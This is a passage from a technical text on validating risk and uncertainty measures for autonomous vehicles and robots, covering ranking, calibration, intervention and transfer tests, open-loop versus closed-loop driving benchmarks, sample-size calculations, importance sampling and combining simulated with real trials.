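The limit on missed signs in the taxiing example holds only if misses are close to independent, and every goal-oriented measure depends on similar assumptions about errors, the planner and the world. An engineer can check these assumptions together by comparing the measure with what happens to the robot. A ranking test shows whether the episodes with the highest scores ended in the most harm. A calibration test compares stated failure probabilities with observed frequencies. An intervention test shows whether acting on the measure prevents more harm than acting equally often on plain uncertainty. A transfer test repeats these comparisons with another planner, site or robot. A measure can pass one test and fail another. For example, dividing accurate failure probabilities by ten leaves the ranking unchanged, but the robot then fails ten times as often as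 predicted.

### Ranking episodes by harm

If each episode either ends in harm or doesn't, the usual statistic is the area under the curve, which Farid and colleagues used to compare their detectors. If harm comes in degrees, Spearman's rank correlation compares the order of the episodes by score with their order by harm. The correlation is 1 when the two orders agree and near zero when they are unrelated. Ranks don't show how much worse one outcome is than the next, so the engineer should also report the share of all harm that falls in a top group of episodes by score, such as the top tenth.

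The engineer should finalize the measure before collecting the test episodes and read each score a set time before the outcome, such as three seconds. Without that gap, a measure that rises only as the robot hits something will seem to predict collisions very well.

A common mistake is to validate a measure against the same cost function it was built from. Suppose the cost function counts frontal collisions but not being hit from behind, and a car brakes hard for shadows and gets hit from behind. Both the measure and the cost will be low in those episodes, so they can correlate perfectly even though the car was damaged. Nakamura and colleagues partly have this problem, because they chose retraining drives by regret and then used regret as one of their outcomes. Their other main outcome, collision cost, is more convincing, but it is also a term in the planner's reward, from which they compute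 regret. A collision count from the simulator or a contact sensor would be more independent.

### Comparing stated probabilities with frequencies

To test calibration, the engineer groups episodes by stated failure probability and compares the number of failures in each group with the sum of its stated probabilities. If 500 episodes each have a stated probability of 2% and that probability is correct, the expected number of failures is 10, and the actual number will usually be between 4 and 17. A true rate of 3% would produce 15 failures on average, so 500 episodes are often too few to distinguish it from 2%. To test calibration separately by condition, such as day and night, the engineer needs enough episodes in each condition.

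The test is misleading if the robot acts on the measure while the engineer is collecting data. If the robot stops whenever the predicted probability of failure is above 1%, and stopping always prevents the failure, then episodes with a predicted probability of 5% will never fail. The measure will seem to greatly overestimate the risk even if it is exactly right. In simulation, the engineer can turn the interventions off. On a real robot, this is possible only when failures do little damage, such as when an arm drops a foam block.

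### Comparing interventions at the same rate

In the example with 99 trailers and one pedestrian, suppose the car may brake only once. If the monitor uses the standard deviation, the car brakes for a trailer and the total expected loss is 8.0. If the monitor uses the chance of a collision, the car brakes for the pedestrian and the loss is 3.3. An intervention test measures this difference in total loss, including the loss from the interventions themselves, at one or more fixed intervention rates. The engineer should test both monitors on the same episodes with the same response, and set their thresholds on separate data. A third monitor that intervenes at random shows how much of the benefit comes from intervening at all.

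Studies often compare methods that intervene at different rates. Seo and colleagues' UNISafe, for example, intervened about five times as often as the filter without uncertainty, so some of its advantage may have come from intervening more often rather than at better moments.

Cong and Luong compare ways of choosing which frames get extra computation, letting each method choose the same share of frames, 20%, and using random choice as a baseline. Neither the detector's uncertainty nor a hand-written estimate of how critical the scene was did better than random choice in any of the ten main settings. They also count each method's own running time against its time budget. Under a 20% budget, one model that predicted decision value spent so much time preparing its inputs that it could give extra computation to at most 1.7% of frames, and it no longer beat random choice. A monitor on a robot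 has the same problem if it takes computing time from the perception model.

### Testing with another planner, site or robot

A transfer test measures how much the same statistics fall in a new setting. When testing at a new site, the engineer should keep the measure and its thresholds unchanged. A goal-oriented measure is supposed to change with the planner, so when testing a new planner, the engineer should report separately how well the old scores work and how well the method works after they are recalculated.

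Splitting the data at random by frame is the usual mistake, because neighbouring frames are almost identical and a test frame will often have a near-copy in the training data. Cong and Luong split their data by scene or recording, and they compute confidence intervals by resampling whole scenes or recordings. On 73 scenes from recordings not used in training, their model removed 7.0 percentage points more of the braking loss than random choice (confidence interval 4.0 to 9.9). The advantage did not carry over to another city in their tests between Boston and Singapore. A test in one new city is also only one observation about new cities, however many frames it contains.

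### Why open-loop results may not carry over

All four tests are much easier to run on recordings than on a moving robot, but a recording contains only the situations the recorded driver got into. Suppose a planner always heads 1° too far left. At 10 m/s, the car drifts 17 cm sideways every second and crosses an 80 cm margin in 4.6 seconds. Another planner alternates between 1° too far left and 1° too far right at ten frames a second, so the car moves less than 2 cm from side to side. An open-loop test gives both planners the same average error. The test also can't show whether the first planner would steer back after drifting, because the human driver never drifted.

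The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives further reasons why open-loop and closed-loop results disagree. Open-loop scores often penalise a valid alternative, such as changing lanes slightly later than the human did, and usually leave out how other road users would react. Closed-loop results depend on the controller, the simulator's physics and chance events, so they aren't necessarily correct when the two disagree.

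### From steering error to planning scores

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained a range of networks to steer a car from camera images in the simulator CARLA. They compared each network's steering error on recorded drives with how well it drove. Two networks with the same error could drive very differently, and some with very low errors drove very badly. Steering error correlated better with driving performance when the test images came from cameras pointing 30° to the left and right, perhaps because these images resemble what a car sees after turning off course. Other error measures also correlated better, such as how often the network confused left, straight on and right. The best measures correlated with driving performance more than 60% better than squared error did. The networks controlled only the steering, while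 an automated expert with full knowledge of the scene controlled the speed.

Dauner and others (2023) found a similar gap for planners. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) summarises that work as finding no meaningful correlation between distance from the recorded path and how well a planner drove in closed loop. The method with the best open-loop score in the 2023 nuPlan competition drove poorly in the closed-loop test. Zhiqi Li and others then showed that a simple network could match the best open-loop results on nuScenes using only the car's own speed and acceleration, without images.

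Dauner and others responded with a new benchmark, *NAVSIM* (2024). The car plans once from real sensor data, and a simple simulation carries out the plan for four seconds while other road users follow their recorded paths. The score is

N × D × (5T + 2C + 5E) / 12,

where N falls to zero for most collisions that are the car's fault and D falls to zero if it leaves the road. T, C and E score time to collision, comfort and progress. A safe, comfortable plan with 80% progress gets 0.92, and the same plan with a serious collision gets zero. The score correlated better with closed-loop results than nuPlan's older open-loop score did. Both correlations rose when the closed-loop runs lasted 4 seconds instead of 15, which suggests that the scores miss effects that build up over time. Making the other vehicles react to the car had little effect on the correlation.

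Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, added a second stage to test recovery from such effects. For each scene, they render camera images in advance from positions around the point that the human driver reached after four seconds. The planner makes a second plan from each position xᵢ. If its first plan ended at x̂, the second score for position xᵢ gets a weight proportional to

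exp(−‖xᵢ − x̂‖² / (2σ²)),

where σ sets how fast the weight falls with distance. Positions near the end of the first plan therefore count most. The final score is the first score times the weighted average of the second ones. This takes about a sixth as many simulation steps as closed-loop testing, and the steps can run in parallel.

Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, kept the comparison with recorded human actions but gave more weight to frames where the model was uncertain. The weight is a power of the variance across several dropout passes. They tested 82 versions of a driving model in CARLA on 36 routes averaging 1.5 km. Wang and colleagues collected published results for methods that other researchers had tested on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in CARLA, and ran no new drives.

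| Study | Open-loop score | Correlation with closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues, 83 planners | One stage | 0.83 |
| | Two stages | 0.89 |
| Aich and colleagues, 82 model versions | Share of wrong steering directions | 0.22 |
| | Share of large relative errors | 0.56 |
| | Uncertainty-weighted error | 0.69 |
| Wang and colleagues, 8 methods | Avoiding collisions | 0.45 |
| | Progress | 0.83 |
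| | Full NAVSIM score | 0.90 |

The first two studies report linear correlations, and Wang and colleagues report rank correlations. They also report a correlation of −0.36 between position error and driving score across seven methods, but the values in their table give about −0.14. Either correlation is too weak to be useful with so few methods.

### What these correlations leave open

With only eight methods, the approximate 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 0.98 for the correlation of 0.90, and from about −0.4 to 0.9 for the correlation of 0.45. The data therefore can't establish that progress predicts driving better than avoiding collisions does. The closed-loop score also favours progress because it rewards completing the route. A ranking test for a safety measure should use collisions as its outcome rather than a score that combines collisions with progress.

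The method SafeDrive had the best results on all of NAVSIM's safety terms but came fifth in closed loop. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for driving too slowly. That explanation is doubtful, because they also say the version of Bench2Drive they used reports slow driving separately. SafeDrive also made better progress on NAVSIM than two of the methods that beat it in closed loop.

The correlations in Cao and colleagues' study are more precise, but the 83 planners received the true positions of all objects, so the correlations show that the two-stage score predicts how well a planner drives with perfect perception, not how much harm perception errors do. The models in Aich and colleagues' study used images, and replacing dropout with an ensemble raised the correlation from 0.69 to 0.80. But Aich and colleagues optimised the weights in the metric and do not report checking it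 on models left out of that step. They also tested small remote-controlled vehicles. The uncertainty-weighted error had the highest correlation with every driving outcome in short staged scenarios, but the unweighted action error predicted the driving score better on a longer outdoor route.

Open-loop and closed-loop rankings can also agree on the worst model but disagree on the best. *DriveE2E* (2025) compared five driving models in simulations built from real traffic. VAD had the lowest open-loop error, but UniAD drove best in closed loop. The model with the highest open-loop error also drove worst. An open-loop test may therefore be enough to discard a poor model but not to choose between two good ones.

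The table also compares whole models rather than episodes. Averaging over many scenes removes most of the error in individual scores, so a score can rank 83 planners correctly without showing which moments are dangerous. A runtime monitor has to rank moments, and the evidence that a score can do this is weaker. In Cong and Luong's closed-loop check, the single-decision value had the right sign in 57% of cases, with an interval that includes chance.

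In Nakamura and colleagues' retraining experiment, ranking the five versions of the forecaster by position error (open-loop) and by collision cost (closed-loop) gave the same order only on high-regret drives. On low-regret drives, the version with the lowest position error had a higher collision cost than the original. Even on high-regret drives, the size of the difference in position error poorly predicted the size of the difference in collision cost. Training on all the drives gave an average position error only 2% lower than training on the high-regret ones (0.326 against 0.333), but a collision cost about a third as high. The test included only three high-regret drives, so the experiment needs repeating.

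*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* recommends at least one test on real recordings and one closed-loop test with road users that react. Both tests also make sense for goal-oriented measures, because recordings contain real sensor errors and closed-loop simulation shows the consequences of such errors.

### How many runs a claim needs

If the probability of failure is p and runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that p is below 1 in 1,000, this chance must be at most 5% when p equals 1 in 1,000:

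0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 = 2,994.2.

The robot therefore needs 2,995 runs without a failure. At five minutes each, that is about 250 hours. As a rule of thumb, the number of failure-free runs needed is three divided by the limit, so a limit of 1 in a million requires about three million runs. If the engineer decides in advance to allow one failure, the 1 in 1,000 claim requires about 4,740 runs.

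A safe robot can easily fail this test. If its true failure rate is 1 in 2,000, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 runs without a failure. To have a 90% chance, it would need a failure rate of about 1 in 28,000.

Comparing two monitors also takes many runs. If the robot fails in 2% of runs with one monitor and 1% with the other, a test at the usual 5% significance level needs about 2,300 independent runs with each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Replaying the same scenarios with both monitors can reduce this number, because scenarios with the same outcome under both add no noise to the comparison.

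### Runs that are not independent

Suppose the 2,995 runs come from 100 rooms, with about 30 runs in each. If failure depends entirely on the room, there are only 100 independent observations, and the engineer can claim only that the failure rate is below 3%, rather than below 0.1%. A common approximation for the equivalent number of independent runs divides the total by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of runs per room and r is the correlation between runs in the same room. With r = 0.1 and m = 30, the divisor is 3.9, so the runs are equivalent to about 770 independent ones and support an upper limit on the failure rate of about 1 in 260.

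Test runs can be correlated because they share the same weather, operator, batch of objects or stretch of road. Repeating a deterministic simulation with the same random seed adds no information. Earlier runs also become weaker evidence when the perception model or planner changes, because they tested a different version of the system.

### Searching for rare failures

With importance sampling, the engineer draws conditions x from a distribution q that has more dangerous cases than the real distribution p. The weighted estimate of the failure probability is

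p̂ = (1/N) Σ 1[run i fails] × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

For the braking car at 10 m/s, ordinary sampling would take about two million runs to estimate the crash probability of 5 in 100,000 to within a tenth of its value. If the engineer instead draws errors from a Gaussian centred on the crash threshold of 11.7 m, half the runs end in a crash, and about 440 runs give the same precision.

The estimate covers only the failures that q can produce. If the detector also misses the obstacle completely in 1 approach in 1,000, and q contains no complete misses, the estimate stays at 5 in 100,000 when the true figure is about 105 in 100,000. The standard error stays small, so it doesn't reveal the error. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) makes the related point that a driving simulator rarely has exactly the real mix of conditions,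 which biases a guarantee from importance sampling.

Adaptive stress testing, which Lee and others (2020) describe for aircraft collision avoidance, uses reinforcement learning to look for a likely path to failure. A learning algorithm chooses the disturbances at each step, such as sensor errors or another driver's movements. It gets a large reward if the run ends in failure, and a penalty at each step that is larger for less probable disturbances. If the run ends safely, it gets a further penalty that depends on how far the run was from failure, which guides the search before it has found any failures.

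For the braking car at 15 m/s and 30 frames a second, with a new error in every frame, an ideal search would find overestimates of just over 0, 0.5 and 1 m in the last three frames before it is too late to brake. Each error is well within one standard deviation (3 m), so a crash doesn't require any large error. But only 0.6% of approaches end in a crash, and the search doesn't estimate that probability.

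A search that finds no failure is only weak evidence that failures are rare. The runs in a search aren't independent samples, so the formula for failure-free runs doesn't apply, however many runs there are. The algorithm may keep exploring one part of the space, or the distance penalty may steer it away from runs that look safe until just before they fail. A search also can't find failures that the simulator can't produce. For example, if the simulator draws each frame's error independently, a search can't show how often the real model misses an object for many frames in a row.

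### Errors in the simulated sensor

A closed-loop test of perception needs either simulated sensor data or a simulated error for each frame. Drawing errors from a formula is fast, as in Katz and colleagues' search for acceptable detectors, but the formula may leave out errors that persist across frames or affect several objects at once. Rendered images let the real perception model run, but it may not make the same mistakes on them as on real images.

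Newer simulators build their images from real recordings. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes AlpaSim, which uses neural rendering for closed-loop tests with realistic images. Cao and colleagues use Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many small coloured blobs that can be drawn from new viewpoints. They leave out recordings with lens flare or water droplets on the lens, and discard reconstructions that look poor. This filtering is reasonable for comparing planners, but it removes some of the conditions in which a perception model is most likely to fail.

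An engineer can check the simulated sensor by rendering the same scenes that a real camera recorded and running the perception model on both versions. The model's errors on the two should match in size, direction and duration, not only on average. The most relevant comparison is how often the planner issues different commands for the two versions, since a visible difference in the images may not affect the robot.

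### Trials on real robots

Real trials avoid these problems, but studies seldom run many. Badithela and colleagues note that most studies of robot manipulation report success rates from about 20 to 40 trials. If a robot succeeds in 24 of 30 trials, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 61% to 92%.

Pairing makes a comparison more precise. The experimenter puts the same object in the same place for both monitors or policies, A and B, and chooses at random which one goes first. In 50 such pairs, suppose both succeed 30 times, both fail 8 times, only A succeeds 10 times and only B succeeds twice. If A and B were equally good, each of the 12 pairs with different outcomes would be equally likely to favor either one, and a result at least this uneven would occur 3.9% of the time. An analysis that ignores the pairing compares 40 successes with 32, and a difference at least that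 large would occur about 7.5% of the time.

Experimenters often want to stop once the answer looks clear. Checking an ordinary 5%-level test ten times at equal intervals raises the chance of a false positive to about 19%. A sequential test avoids this increase. One version runs A and B in paired trials, starts with a stake of 1, and multiplies it by 1.5 whenever only A succeeds and by 0.5 whenever only B does. If the two are equally good, the expected multiplier is 1, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The experimenter can therefore check after every trial and stop once the stake reaches 20. Eight pairs in a row in which only A succeeds are enough, since 1.5⁸ is 25.6. With ten such pairs for A and two for B, the stake is 14.4, so the experiment has to continue.

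### Combining simulated and real trials

Badithela and colleagues use many simulated trials to make a few real ones more informative. They run n trials both on the robot and in simulation, and N more in simulation only. If Y is the real score and f the simulated one, the simplest version of their estimate is

μ̂ = (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − fᵢ) + (1/N) Σ fⱼ.

The first sum covers the n paired trials and the second covers the N simulated ones. If the robot averages 0.62 in the paired trials, and the simulator averages 0.70 on those same trials and 0.74 on the extra ones, the estimate is 0.74 − (0.70 − 0.62) = 0.66. The correction removes the simulator's average bias, so the simulator's results can be too high or too low overall, as long as they predict which trials will go well.

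Extra simulations help only if Y − f varies less than Y. If the real score Y and the simulated score f each have variance σ², and their correlation is ρ, the variance of Y − f is 2σ²(1 − ρ), which is below σ² only if ρ is above 0.5.

The experiments used 60 paired trials, in which a real arm picked up objects, mostly toy kitchen items. For a policy trained only to pick up a tomato, the correlation between real and simulated results was 0.72. Adding 700 simulations narrowed the 90% confidence interval from an average width of 0.187 to 0.16, and reduced the number of real trials needed for that width by over 25%. For π₀, a general-purpose policy, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was over 20%. When Badithela and colleagues left out one difficult starting position, the correlation for π₀ fell to about −0.05 and the simulations gave no benefit. The policy, robot and simulator were the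 same, so an engineer has to measure the correlation for each set of test conditions.

The confidence intervals are valid for any number of trials if the real and simulated cases come from the same distribution. In these experiments, the extra simulated objects came from a separate online collection, so the guarantee does not strictly apply. The experiments checked how often the intervals contain the true average by using two versions of a simulator, with a correlation of 0.97 between them, rather than a real robot. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applies the same kind of estimate to fine manipulation, using simulated scenes reconstructed by Gaussian splatting.

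Since Y can be any score between 0 and 1, the method could also estimate how much harm a robot avoids by acting on a goal-oriented measure. The method is much less useful for rare failures. If a robot fails once in 1,000 runs, 60 real trials will include no failure 94% of the time, so they can't show whether the simulator reproduces those failures.
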